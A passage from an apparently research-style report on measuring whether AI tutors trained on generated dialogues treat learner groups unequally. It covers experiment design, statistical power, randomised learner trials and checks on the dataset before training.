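Here the original model already has a gap of 4 points. Training on human turns adds 1 point, and training on generated turns adds 5. Replacing human turns with generated ones therefore widens the gap by 4 points, from 5 to 9. An auditor who tested only the model trained on generated turns would attribute all 9 points to those turns.

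Teachers can be biased too, so the human dialogues are not a neutral standard for comparison. If MathDial's mostly British teachers had helped some learners less than others, the second version could have learned to do the same. Generated turns might then look harmless next to human ones even if they made the original model worse.

The same experiment can also test the other two causes. To test the effect of the prompt, the researchers would repeat the audit of all three versions with a different system prompt. To test the effect of later training, they would put the second and third versions through the same preference training and audit them before and after.

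A further version could show what in the generated dialogues causes the extra gap. The researchers would shuffle learners' names and pronouns among the dialogues to break any link between them and the help the tutor gives. If the extra gap disappears after training on the shuffled data, that link was probably the cause. If it remains, the cause could be the learners' language variety, the tutor's general style or the kind of pattern involved in subliminal learning.

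Rath's study of everyday instructions has the same basic structure, but it tested how models answer questions about people, not how they teach. A tutoring version would replace those questions with an audit of tutor moves.

North and Ormerod came close with essay marking, but they did not break down the trained models' marks by group. They could do so for the larger groups in their test set, which contains essays by 914 English learners and 1,172 pupils with a disability, but by only 73 American Indian or Alaskan Native pupils.

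The number of training runs may limit such an experiment more than the number of audit prompts. If *s* is the standard deviation of the gap across runs on the same data, and each version has *k* runs, the standard error of the difference between two trained versions is

√(2*s*² / *k*)

If *s* is 2 percentage points, the standard error with eight runs each is 1 point, so the 4-point difference in the example would be unlikely to be due to chance. With one run each, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

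#### From model to learner

To find out whether the extra bias affects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign real learners to the two trained versions. *StudentBench* (2026) used a similar design to compare tutors in general. It randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, to different AI tutors, human tutoring, or no tutoring. Those with an AI tutor were not told which model they had.

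If training a tutor on generated turns instead of human turns widened the learning gap between two equal-sized groups by 0.05 SD, detecting the effect would take about 50,000 learners. Adjusting for a pre-test that correlated at 0.8 with the final score would cut the number to about 18,000, still roughly ten times the size of the Sierra Leone trial. For biases this small, developers will usually have to act on audits of the tutor without waiting for proof of harm to learners.

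### Checks on the dataset before training

Checking the dialogues before training takes less work than training a tutor and auditing it. To check for cultural defaults, a developer can count the names, currencies and places in the dialogues and calculate their entropy. To check language variety, the developer can search the learners' turns for forms such as "ain't nobody" and read the tutor's replies. If the dataset contains none of these forms, it needs new dialogues that include them. It might instead contain many but have the tutor correct them in mathematics lessons, in which case the replies need rewriting.

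Differential treatment requires a comparison between groups. A developer can label the tutor moves and calculate

dataset gap = share of turns that reveal the answer to group A − share that reveal it to group B

The comparison should use similar problems and mistakes for each group, since a generator might give one group harder work. If the true shares were 30% and 35%, a developer would need to label about 1,400 tutor turns per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many turns came from the same dialogues.

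Many datasets don't identify the learner's group. SocraTeach's learner prompt, for instance, specifies no background. In that case, the developer can test the generator by having it write the next tutor turn in the same conversation for learners with different names. The developer can also run this test before paying for the full dataset.

The equivalent check for generated scores compares how far each group's scores moved from human scores. It should also cover the spread of scores, because there can be a shortage of top scores even when the average looks normal. In North and Ormerod's training data, 3.5% of essays had the highest score when people had marked 90% of the essays, compared with 2.3% when people had marked only 10%.

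North and Ormerod suggest correcting the trained model so that its average mark matches the human average. This would fix overall strictness, but raising every mark by the same amount would leave any gap between groups unchanged. A developer who finds a gap has to correct the scores that cause it or collect more human scores for the affected groups.

The checks should also cover the dialogues that a filter removes. Suppose a model rejects 5% of dialogues with learners who write in Standard English and 20% of those with learners who write in African American English. The remaining dialogues might show no problems, but the tutor would be trained on a smaller share of the second group's dialogues. Developers can find such a difference if they keep the rejected dialogues. If they also record the generator's version and prompts, they can rerun the generation when a later audit finds a bias.
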